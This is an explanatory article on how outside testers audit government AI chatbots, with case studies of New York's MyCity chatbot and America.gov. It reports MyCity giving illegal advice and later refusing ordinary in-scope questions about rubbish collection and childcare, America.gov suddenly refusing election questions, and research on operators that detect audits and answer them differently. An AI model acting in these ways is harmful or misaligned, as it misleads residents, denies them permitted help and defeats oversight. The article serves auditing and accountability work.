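# How journalists and outside testers audit government AI systems

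## What outside testers do and what they cannot see

An outside audit of a government AI system is a planned test by people who neither run the system nor answer to those who do. Most of these testers are journalists, academic researchers or campaigners, and they have often worked without any help from the agency. They have tested a risk score that American courts use, fraud models that Dutch cities built to pick welfare recipients for investigation, chatbots that answer residents' questions about rules and benefits, and language models that US officials used to review contracts and grants.

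*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the work of journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as an audit, even though it has exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) does count journalists as third-party auditors, provided the organisation under audit has not hired them. The label matters less than the powers that come with it. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and all of them gave auditors some access to confidential records or premises, whereas a reporter testing a city chatbot can use only the text box available to the public.

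An agency testing its own system has far more information than outside testers do. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of a chatbot that answers questions from British government guidance. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions, and the accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Staff could read what real people had asked, and in the first pilot they scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. Outsiders can almost never do that. The test sounds strict, because an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. But the same organisation built the chatbot, designed the test and reported the score, and outsiders can't check the 90% because the service keeps its test questions and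 ideal answers private.

A tool may also perform worse in daily use than in its pilot. In October 2026, the British campaign group Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that spot checks of a Home Office tool that summarises asylum cases found higher error rates than the pilot had. Experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries the tool generated between April and July.

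Regulators and state auditors usually see more of a system than reporters do, but less than the agency that runs it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that each kind of auditor typically has. Official reviewers can examine documentation or logs and sometimes the model itself, while researchers and civil society groups usually see only inputs and outputs. The paper adds that nobody sees everything, because internal teams know the system best but outsiders and users encounter behaviour that controlled tests miss. Official testers have overlooked large problems. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. NIST measured them only after outside researchers had published their own audit. It then found that the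 software misidentified Asian and African American people as much as 100 times as often as it did white men.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system an auditor can examine. Black-box access means choosing inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers contextual material such as code, documentation and training data. A more detailed classification is more useful for government systems, because much of what outsiders obtain consists of documents.

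| What the tester has | What the tester can do | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Submit chosen inputs and read the outputs | Hidden instructions, model version, other people's questions |
| Records of outcomes | Compare past scores or decisions with what later happened | How the system arrived at a score |
| Reconstruction | Build a working copy from documents and data, then run any input through it | Whether the copy matches the original |
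| Model and data | Run the real model and trace which inputs move the result | What staff did with the result |
| Code and prompts | Read the rules and instructions, and look for mistakes in them | Which inputs went in and what came out, case by case |
| Full decision record | Follow one decision from input to official act | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because the same training data or design can yield models that behave quite differently. Only a test of the finished model gives evidence about that model, so access to its training data or design documents doesn't replace testing. A reporter who can use a public chatbot may therefore know more about its behaviour than an official who has only the design documents, though the reporter will learn little about the developers' intentions.

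The agency usually decides which records to hand over. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health coverage. The auditor was given aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Trimming and anonymising the individual records could sharply increase the error in the measured gap between groups. An agency can therefore release data in good faith that still gives the auditor an unreliable result.

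How much access to a model's internals helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the resources they had. For measuring the gap in a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries were mostly enough, and access to the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. But when a dishonest operator returned the model's answer to a different input, an auditor that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance at detecting it, however many queries it made. The models audited in these two experiments were tiny classifiers with five inputs, far simpler than a government chatbot, but the same concern applies to government systems. An operator who recognises a test can treat it specially, and a tester who sees only the outputs has little chance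 of noticing.

### From question to answer in a government chatbot

GOV.UK Chat is a useful example because the Government Digital Service has described it in some detail, in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in an official transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025). Software first rejects questions that contain personal data such as phone numbers. A language model then sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or something that guidance can answer. A search compares the question's meaning with roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 government pages and retrieves the closest. The language model (Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the record) receives the question, the passages and a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally never seen by users. One instruction is to rely only on official guidance. After a further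 automated check, the user gets the answer with links to its sources.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Even if operators set it to always pick the most likely one, the output may still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which chips add numbers. The order changes the rounding errors, occasionally enough to change which word the model picks.

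The chatbot also behaves differently after the operator swaps the model, edits the instructions or updates the documents, a problem called version drift. To explain one real answer, a tester would need its original decision context, which covers the exact input, instructions, model version, retrieved documents and settings, plus what officials did with the output. GOV.UK Chat keeps much of this, storing questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, but only for its own AI team. A reporter who types in a user's question six months later is testing a similar, perhaps very similar, system, so the test doesn't establish what that user saw.

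### How a structured test works

Testers begin with questions that have a known right answer, called the ground truth. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned 2,781 pages of the British government's website into 22,066 questions with expected answers, and three people reviewed a sample of 100. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of commercial chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, used 22 questions with benchmark answers and scored the replies by hand. The large set covers obscure rules that a reporter would never think of, while the small one is short enough for a sceptical reader to go through every question. The answers in both sets can go out of date because rules change.

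Next the tester fixes the wording before seeing any output. Otherwise the tester could easily keep rephrasing a question until the system fails and then report the failure. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box results depend heavily on how evaluators design their inputs. Fixed wording only partly solves this problem, since real users will phrase things in ways the tester didn't foresee.

Then the tester repeats each question, starting a new session each time so that earlier turns don't affect the answer. If a wrong answer has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An error that occurs 5% of the time has a 14% chance of appearing in three tries and a 64% chance in twenty. Even if all twenty answers are correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Full Fact asked its questions every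 day for ten weeks, which could also reveal version drift.

To find out whether a detail affects a system's output, the tester changes only that detail. In a paired test, two inputs differ in one trait, such as sex or skin colour. The tester runs each version several times to avoid mistaking random variation for bias.

The log should include the date, the exact input, the full output and, if outsiders can find it out, the version. In another trial, Full Fact could not tell which versions of the chatbots people were getting in apps or online, so it used the companies' interfaces for programmers. This was a sensible fallback, though the versions it tested may have differed slightly from those the public uses.

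Someone who knows the subject then judges the answers, as the doctor did in Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists several sources of error in judging: human raters disagree, user feedback is selective, and models acting as judges can favour longer answers or their own. Majithia and colleagues used a small Llama model as their judge while also testing it, and they warn that its score may be too high as a result.

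Last, the tester sends the findings to the agency and asks for comment. The agency may point out a wrong benchmark answer or explain a setting that the tester couldn't see. It may also quietly fix the fault, so the tester has to complete the log before sending the findings.

### Six claims that need different evidence

A finished audit can support some of the following claims and not others, and news reports tend to slide from one to the next.

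1. The failure can happen. One well-logged output is enough.
2. The failure happens at a certain rate. This takes a denominator, the total against which the tester counts errors. A wrong answer to 8 of 20 questions is a 40% error rate on those 20 questions, and it equals the public's error rate only if the public asks similar things.
3. The failure affects some people more than others. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* put questions from same-day BBC reporting to six commercial chatbots for 14 days. Average accuracy ran from 88.9% to 91.3% in five of the regional services and was 79.3% in Hindi, a gap that a single overall score would have buried.
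4. The failure has a particular cause. A bad search result, an outdated page, a careless instruction and a weak model can all produce the same wrong sentence. Casper and colleagues stress that black-box testers can't examine such components separately.
5. Someone relied on the output. Evidence for this has to come from users, officials or case files. Experiments help a little: in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with more trust in chatbots were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot had given them a wrong one.
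6. The failure did a certain amount of harm. This requires everything above except the cause, along with some idea of what each mistake cost.

### Counting the harm

A piece of bookkeeping ties the claims about rate, reliance and harm together:

harm = uses × share wrong × share relied on × average damage

The "share relied on" is the share of wrong answers that people acted on, and the "average damage" is the damage per wrong answer acted on. With those definitions the formula is exact, because it only counts things in stages, but finding the numbers to put into it is difficult.

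A black-box test can estimate the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong, but only for the questions the tester chose. It doesn't show how often the chatbot is used, which the agency knows and outsiders usually guess from proxies. For instance, Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported that the app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot opened to them, but not how many will ask it about a visa. The test also can't show whether people relied on the answers or were harmed by them, because that depends on what they did next.

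Testers who estimate losses by multiplying the average for each factor will go wrong when errors cluster in rare, serious questions. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 questions. 950 are routine, with 2% of the answers wrong and £5 lost when someone acts on a wrong one. The other 50 are serious, with 40% wrong and £2,000 lost. People act on half of all wrong answers. The overall error rate is 3.9%, and the average sum at stake across all questions is about £105. Multiplying gives 1,000 × 0.039 × 0.5 × £105, or roughly £2,000. Counting the two groups separately gives about £48 for the routine questions and £20,000 for the serious ones, so the product of averages is too low by a factor of ten. A tester who drew 50 of the questions at random would expect to find only one wrong answer to a serious question.

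Testers should be wary of averages because real scores can be heavily skewed. Majithia and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its factual claims matched the official answer. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 and a mean of 0.81, and the median was above the mean for all 11 models, so most answers were close to perfect and a minority were very bad. The models almost never declined to answer. The Open Data Institute singled out one bad answer, which told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. That mistake could cost someone money and cause worry, but it would lower the score no more than a mistake about a library's opening hours.

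The safer method is to calculate the harm for each class of question and add up the results, which requires deciding in advance how serious each class is. This can change how the systems rank. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested voice systems and gave life-threatening errors ten times the weight of minor service friction. The rankings by weighted risk and by plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.48. One system ranked among the three safest despite an accuracy of 9%, largely because it kept asking for clarification when it should have acted.

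The formula also leaves out what would have happened without the system. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI advice on medical cases, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. For a government chatbot, the fair comparison might be searching the official website or waiting an hour on hold to a call centre. Few outside testers have asked a call centre the same questions they asked the chatbot.

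## New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City added a chatbot to MyCity Business, its website for people who run or want to open a small business. The City of New York (2023) described it as a pilot for the first AI chatbot to serve the whole city, and promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Within six months, reporters had found several answers that would lead a business owner to break the law. The city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years, until a new mayor shut it down in early 2026.

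The reporters tested the chatbot through the public text box. City officials then searched their own chat records for the same mistakes, and the city's auditors later read the internal accuracy reports. The three groups disagreed widely about how often the chatbot was wrong, in large part because they divided the number of errors by different totals.

### The Markup's test

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* on 29 March 2024. Its reporters had typed in questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. After finding errors, they alerted Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director of the legal-aid organisation Legal Services NYC, who ran her own test and found more. The last two rows of this table come from her test.

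| Topic | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords don't have to accept tenants who use them | Landlords may not refuse tenants because of where their income comes from, unless the building is small and the owner or the owner's family lives there |
| Tips | An employer may take workers' tips | Employers may not, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
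| Cash | A restaurant may refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
| Schedule changes | No rules cover telling staff about them | Such rules exist |
| Funeral prices | A funeral business may conceal them | The Federal Trade Commission has outlawed this |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent levels | A landlord may charge any rent | The law limits rents in the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

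These answers are easy to mark because the correct information is in a statute or regulation. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) turns several of the reported errors into yes-or-no criteria. One is whether an answer implies that an employer may keep any part of an employee's tips, contrary to section 196-d of the state's labour law. Two people applying such a criterion to the same saved answer should rarely disagree.

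The errors were also serious. Black called the housing rules fundamental and said the city should take the chatbot down if it couldn't run it responsibly. Quartz noted that discrimination by source of income had been illegal since 2008 and that the city stated this on its own website. A landlord could have found the right answer there, so it is hard to argue that the chatbot was better than nothing on this question.

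In all seven errors, the chatbot told a business or landlord that it could do something the law restricts. None of the errors invented a rule. This pattern may only reflect what the reporters thought worth printing, but it could also be a clue to the cause. If the chatbot searched the small-business pages for a rule on cash payments and found nothing, the language model might have treated that as evidence that no rule existed. Its answer on cash did say that the city had no such regulations. This explanation is a guess that nobody could confirm from the public page. A tester would have needed the retrieved passages and the system prompt, and The Markup found little public information about how the chatbot worked.

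The Markup also didn't report how many questions its staff asked or how many answers were right. Its article therefore shows that these failures could happen, but it can't support an overall error rate. The range of possible questions was far wider than any reporter could cover. The same 2026 paper estimates that a full set of rules for a chatbot like this one would run to about 2,000 provisions, most of them irrelevant to any given question. That figure is rough because a language model drew up the list behind it. Even so, seven topics are plainly a small sample, and reporters and a housing specialist chose them because mistakes there would matter.

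Real users may have run into errors too. Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade association for the city's restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies and that he had seen some himself. The Markup also got similar errors when it asked in other languages.

### Ten wrong answers out of ten

The chatbot did not always give the same answer to the same question. When a Markup reporter asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, it correctly answered yes. Ten staff members then separately asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer.

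This small repeat test is the strongest statistical evidence in the article. If the chance of a wrong answer is p each time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is p¹⁰. That is about one in a thousand when p is 50%, and it reaches 5% when p is about 74%. So with 95% confidence, the error rate for that question was above about 74%. This bound is one-sided because only the lowest plausible value matters here. The reporter's correct answer arguably belongs in the count as well. Ten wrong out of eleven lowers the bound to about 64%, which is still a very high error rate for a question about landlords' legal duties.

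The calculation treats the ten answers as independent. As far as the article shows, the staff used separate conversations, but they all used the version of the chatbot running at the time. If its search step kept returning the same unhelpful passage, all ten answers would have been affected. The 74% therefore applies to the chatbot as it was when they asked. The reporter's correct answer may have been luck, or the city may have changed something in between, and an outsider can't tell which.

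The bound also applies only to that question in that wording. It does not measure how the chatbot handled questions about permits or parking, or mean that the chatbot was wrong three-quarters of the time overall.

The repeat test shows that a single check can mislead. At an error rate of 74%, someone who asked once had a 26% chance of getting the correct answer. An official who read the article, tried the question once and got the correct answer could easily have concluded that the reporters were mistaken or that the fault had already been fixed.

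### The city's reply and the retests

Before publication, a spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the city agency in charge of the chatbot, told The Markup that the pilot would improve and had already given "thousands of people" timely, accurate answers. In the statement The Markup printed, the spokesperson didn't dispute the specific errors. A chatbot can answer thousands of easy questions correctly and still be wrong about vouchers nearly every time.

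At a press conference on 2 April, Mayor Eric Adams said he had passed the whole story to his staff and told them to fix the problems, but he kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the chatbot's page had previously carried a small note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". By then, the page more prominently described the chatbot as a beta product, advised users to check every answer against the links or the main website, and told them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

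A warning like this may make users more careful, but it is odd on a service the city launched to help businesses comply with regulations and avoid fines. The Markup had also found that the chatbot often gave answers without links, which made the advice to check them hard to follow.

Other people then began testing the chatbot. A tenant lawyer asked it whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and posted a screenshot of the answer, an unqualified no. The Markup asked the chatbot the identical question twice and got two answers, both very different from the lawyer's. One included a disclaimer the reporters hadn't seen before, that the chatbot was an AI language model and not a lawyer. They suspected that the city was changing the system as they tested it.

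Records that the city published later fit that suspicion. The City of New York's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of changes to the chatbot's prompts and settings in April 2024, a move to GPT-4 Turbo in May and another to GPT-4o in June. It doesn't give exact days, so the first changes may have come just before or just after The Markup's retest. By the summer, the city had replaced the version that gave ten wrong answers out of ten, so outsiders could no longer test it.

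The April changes did not fix everything at once. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports the answers the Associated Press got when it tried its own questions on 3 April. According to the chatbot, an employer could legally fire a worker who complained about sexual harassment, didn't disclose a pregnancy or refused to cut off dreadlocks. It also answered that businesses could put rubbish in black bags and didn't have to compost, contrary to two of the mayor's best-known waste policies. Another answer was that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat if it assessed the damage and informed customers. The magazine *Entrepreneur* asked whether a business had to display an item's full price, including any credit card surcharge. The chatbot answered no, although a law that took effect that February required it.

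The surcharge rule was only weeks old, so an out-of-date page or model might explain the chatbot's error about it. Outdated information is a less likely explanation for the voucher error, because the ban on refusing vouchers was about 16 years old.

These retests confirm that the chatbot gave bad answers beyond those on The Markup's original list. They are a poor measure of how often it failed, because by then journalists and amused readers were looking for bad answers, and few people would have posted a screenshot of a correct one.

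### What the city found in its own records

Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, made the best argument in its defence at a City Council hearing on 30 September 2024. He said that after the news reports the city had assessed "every time the chatbot had been asked any one of those questions", and that such failures were rare apart from the cases already reported. The exchange appears in *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* on citymeetings.nyc, which publishes transcripts of the city's public meetings.

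If Fraser's account of the city's review is right, the review matters more than any of the retests, because the city could see how many members of the public had asked about vouchers or tips and the reporters couldn't. According to Fraser, the review used real conversations and looked for the same failures the reporters had documented. Its finding would mean that much of the bad advice on record went to journalists who knew it was bad.

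Fraser's sentence could mean that few people asked those questions, or that many asked and most got the right answer. The Markup's repeat test makes the second reading unlikely. If 100 other people had asked about vouchers in the same words while the error rate was 74% or more, the city should have found at least about 74 wrong answers, which is more than a few. The public may have used other wordings that worked better, but it is more likely that few people asked. That would also be good news, because an error does no harm if nobody encounters it.

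The review covered only "those questions", meaning the ones in the news, so it could not show whether the chatbot gave equally bad answers on topics no reporter had tried. At the same hearing, Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez told Fraser that people had still been getting inaccurate answers the week before, even on basic matters like where to find a permit.

The city may also have deleted some of the records it needed. In March 2024 The Markup reported that, according to a notice on the chatbot's page, the city would review questions to improve the answers and deal with harmful content, but would otherwise delete the data within 30 days. The chatbot had been running for about 165 days when the article appeared. If the city followed the notice and began its search that day, "every time" would have meant every time in the last 30 days, the only period with full records and less than a fifth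 of the time the chatbot had been running.

Conversations that staff had already picked out for review may have been kept for more than 30 days, but they don't suit this purpose, because a wrong answer that a landlord believed and nobody noticed would have been deleted by then.

The city may have kept more than the notice implied. In citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), Fraser tells Gutiérrez that the city collects data on the questions people ask, the accuracy of the answers, the number of people served and the business areas they search, but nothing that identifies the user. Staff could have done the review he described with anonymous questions and answers but not with monthly totals, and he didn't specify which the city stored. He also gave no date for the review, no count of conversations and no explanation of how staff had found differently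 worded versions of the same question.

The date of the review matters. According to the compliance report, the city introduced advanced question classification in August 2024. If staff did the review before then, they probably had to rely on keyword searches, which would miss some of the ways people ask about vouchers. If they did it afterwards, the conversations from before the article should already have passed the 30-day limit.

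Council members asked again four weeks later. In citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), Alex Foard of the technology office says that model upgrades and other changes had reduced the errors, including cases where the chatbot gave information when it should have declined. Foard had no figures but offered to ask colleagues for them, and couldn't describe the testing done before the launch. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), Fraser had told the September hearing that there had been a lot of in-house testing, plus "sentiment testing" in which members of the public tried the chatbot and gave their views on its look and feel. Sentiment testing was unlikely to catch an error about tips, since most people don't know the labour code.

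The city's count of complaints is also a weak measure of the chatbot's accuracy. The Department of Small Business Services received 16 questions or complaints about the business website in 2024, a small number for a site with well over 100,000 visitors. But people complain about an answer when they know it's wrong, and a restaurant owner who asks about the rule on tips probably doesn't know it and may not notice an error.

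Fraser's account is plausible and fits the chatbot's modest traffic, and none of this is reason to think he was untruthful. But only the city could check his claim, and under its own deletion policy it was continually destroying most of the evidence.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, examined the chatbot next. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (30 December 2025) covers the whole MyCity programme, which had cost more than $100 million and of which the chatbot was a small part. The auditors had far better access than earlier testers. They met the officials in charge, obtained the agency's internal reports on the chatbot for July and August 2025 and ran their own tests.

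In March 2025 the city added material from 311, its general information service, to the chatbot, so people could also ask about matters such as rubbish collection or cash assistance. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 70 of them clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The auditors and the agency drew the following figures from these reports, and all of the figures have some basis.

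| Figure | How it is calculated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 71% negative (auditors) | 50 thumbs down out of 70 ratings | Ignores everyone who didn't rate |
| About 2.25% negative (agency) | Apparently thumbs down as a share of all questions | Counts everyone who didn't rate as satisfied |
| 95% to 99% accurate (agency) | Accurate answers as a share of the questions "recorded" | Leaves out some questions, and answers marked as having "Room for Improvement" |
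| 84.8% to 92.7% accurate in August (auditors) | Accurate answers as a share of all questions asked | Counts the unrecorded questions as failures |
| 48% unanswered | 23 of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered | The auditors don't explain how the agency picked the 48 |

The two figures for negative feedback, 71.4% and 2.3%, seem to come from the same 50 negative ratings, divided by 70 ratings in one case and 2,200 questions in the other. The auditors objected that the agency was counting users who left no rating as satisfied, and noted that the agency's own weekly reports had used the number of ratings as the denominator. They were right, but their own figure has a serious problem too. Only about 3% of questions got a rating, and annoyed users may be much more likely to leave one. If dissatisfied users were ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, 50 negative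 and 20 positive ratings would mean that only 20% of users were dissatisfied. Nobody knows the real ratio, and without it the ratings are compatible with almost any level of dissatisfaction from 2.3% to 99%.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. A landlord who doesn't want tenants with vouchers might well click thumbs up after reading on an official website that he doesn't have to accept them, even though that answer is wrong.

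The dispute about accuracy is more important. The agency divided the number of accurate answers by the number of "recorded" prompts, while the auditors divided by the larger number of questions people had asked. In an invented example, people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them, and staff judge 855 of the answers to be accurate. The agency's method gives 855/900, or 95%, and the auditors' gives 855/1,000, or 85.5%. The true rate is between 85.5%, if the chatbot failed on all 100 unrecorded questions, and 95.5%, if it answered them all correctly. The agency's method is fair if questions went missing at random, but it overstates accuracy if they went missing because something had gone wrong, such as the user never getting a reply. The auditors don't explain why some questions weren't recorded, so readers can't settle the dispute from what they published.

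The auditors' choice is still the better one for a public report, because an agency that loses track of some of its questions shouldn't get a higher score for it. But their range is a cautious estimate, not a measurement of how many answers were false. Like the agency's figure, it depends on the agency's own judgement of which answers were accurate, because the auditors did not re-mark the August answers. The agency also left a middle category, "Room for Improvement", out of its accuracy rate. That category could include an answer with a slightly clumsy sentence or one that omitted a legal exception, and the auditors don't report how many answers were in it.

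Most of the failures the auditors describe were refusals. When asked reasonable questions about rubbish collection schedules, business licences and cash assistance, the chatbot apologised and said it only knew about New York City government topics, even though the questions were about those topics. Of the 48 questions that the agency itself had reviewed, 23 (48%) went unanswered, including who the current mayor was and how to apply for childcare. That percentage can't be used as a general refusal rate, since staff may have selected those questions because they looked like failures. The total of 2,200 questions in two months averages about 250 a week, so if the 48 came from a single weekly report, the 23 unanswered ones would be roughly 9% of an average week's questions.

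This is a very different fault from the one The Markup had found, and the city's repairs may have contributed to it. Fraser had testified that after the upgrade the chatbot told users when a question was outside its scope. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) also reports that the city improved some answers but appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Making a chatbot refuse more questions usually prevents some wrong answers but also loses some right ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for questions about lockouts, but it means that a retest with fewer illegal answers doesn't necessarily show that the chatbot can answer more legal questions correctly.

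The auditors also repeated and reworded questions. When they asked whether a restaurant could dispose of its rubbish five feet from its property line, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again in the same words. A clumsily phrased question about summer camps for a five-year-old got no useful answer, but a better-phrased version did. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the response. The auditors inferred that the chatbot might serve people with learning disabilities or limited English less well.

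The published examples don't establish this, though the worry is reasonable. The rubbish question had already shown that the chatbot's response could change even when the wording stayed the same. If the chatbot refused a given question half the time at random, asking it once in each of two wordings would produce different outcomes half the time, even if the wording had no effect. To tell whether the wording mattered, the auditors would have needed to ask each version perhaps 20 times and compare the refusal rates. They don't report doing so, and they acknowledge that their test results were "not projectable", meaning that the results shouldn't be extended to all questions.

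The auditors found a weakness in the agency's monitoring. They say its August report recorded no inconsistent responses, although their own tests produced them with little trouble. (Elsewhere they write that the July and August reports did flag inconsistent or inaccurate responses, so their account is a little unclear.) Staff who review a week's conversations see most questions only once, so they can't tell from the log that an answer would have been different a minute later. Outside testers have an advantage here, even over staff with the full records, because they can ask the same question repeatedly.

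The agency rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one for structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. In its written reply, printed with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the agency said it already did such testing and reviewed responses every week. It accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". The agency was right on that point, since a few bad answers don't establish an error rate, but it had the data to supply the context. As evidence of its testing, it gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 exercise, which they found had too little detail to assess.

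The auditors write that they retested problematic answers from the media reports, but their examples concern rubbish, summer camps and capital letters. They don't report what the chatbot answered in 2025 about vouchers, tips or cash. They also don't mention Fraser's review of the chat records, though they were better placed than anyone else outside the agency to ask for it.

### The shutdown

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. At a press conference on 28 January, as Vice (2026) reported, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The press conference was about a $12 billion budget gap, and he cited the chatbot as an example of careless spending. By 4 February the city had taken it down and left a notice that the beta test had ended.

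A spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the reporting on the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money. The outside audit therefore contributed to the closure, but nearly two years later and as a budget measure. The closure is not evidence of how accurate the chatbot was. Even in the auditors' lowest figure, which relied on the agency's marking, the chatbot answered more than four in five questions acceptably, and "functionally unusable" is a stronger claim than either side's measurements supported.

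Hoodline (2026) reported in March that NBC New York was still waiting for the MyCity contracts it had requested under the state's freedom of information law. The technology office had first sent a 697-page general agreement about Microsoft services and closed the request, but reopened it after the reporters explained again what they wanted.

### How much harm

The number of uses, one of the four factors in the harm formula, is partly known for New York. More than 19,000 people had asked the chatbot questions by September 2024, according to Fraser in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). In the summer of 2025 it was receiving about 1,100 questions a month. Outsiders do not have a breakdown of these questions by topic, and the harm depends heavily on that.

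The share of wrong answers is only partly known. It was above about 74% for one wording of one question in March 2024. For 2025, the agency's accuracy range implies between 22 and 110 failures in the 2,200 questions of July and August, while the auditors' August range implies about 160 to 330 if July was similar. An unknown but possibly large part of these failures were refusals. The agency reported "nearly zero hallucinations", which it defined to include any false response. If that is roughly correct, most of the failures in 2025 only wasted a few minutes of the user's time and caused some irritation. No comparable figures exist for the first months, when the chatbot was confidently telling users they could do things that were illegal.

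Nobody has measured how often people relied on the chatbot's answers. The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information, and neither the Associated Press nor the Comptroller reported a case. The business owner who contacted Rigie had spotted the errors, so that person probably didn't act on them. The absence of known victims is limited evidence that nobody was harmed, because the people who stood to lose most were not the chatbot's users. If a landlord turned away a family with a voucher, or an employer started keeping a waiter's tips, the family or the waiter would not have known that a chatbot was involved. Neither would appear in the thumbs-down count or among the 16 questions and complaints.

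The average damage is also unknown, and individual cases would range from a fine for using the wrong colour of rubbish bag to the loss of a home.

The most important missing fact is how many users asked whether they had to accept vouchers, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose 1% of the 19,000 users asked, 74% of them got the wrong answer, and one in twenty of those turned a tenant away because of it. Then 190 people would have asked, about 141 would have got wrong answers, and about seven households would have been refused a home. If only one user in a thousand asked, the expected number of refusals falls to less than one. The city's chat records could have shown which share was closer to the truth. Fraser's testimony suggests the lower one, but the city never gave the council the count, and many of the conversations needed to check it were due for deletion before anyone outside the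 agency had asked to see them.

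## The America.gov chatbot

America.gov, a chatbot meant to cover the whole US federal government, began giving different answers within hours of its launch on 29 September 2026, whereas New York's technology office altered its chatbot over many months. America.gov contradicted President Donald Trump about the 2020 election, then refused to discuss the election, and alternated between the two responses until the next afternoon. Several newsrooms recorded parts of this, but none could establish why it happened.

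### Two days of answers and refusals

Trump presented the site in Washington on a Tuesday morning. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) describes the first version as little more than a chatbot, because federal agencies had not yet connected their services to it. The chatbot based its answers on official government sources, which contradict much of what Trump says. Two days before the presentation, he had claimed that grocery prices had come way down. The chatbot cited Bureau of Labor Statistics figures and answered that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025. Trump had also said that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden. The chatbot reported 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under the chapter of bankruptcy law meant for farmers.

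Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported for the Associated Press that the chatbot began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking. It had first answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result. When the reporters asked about the election again, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, had published a report of the reversal by 3:22pm Eastern time. The chatbot also refused to answer the grocery question that afternoon. According to Legum, it was answering questions of this kind again by the evening.

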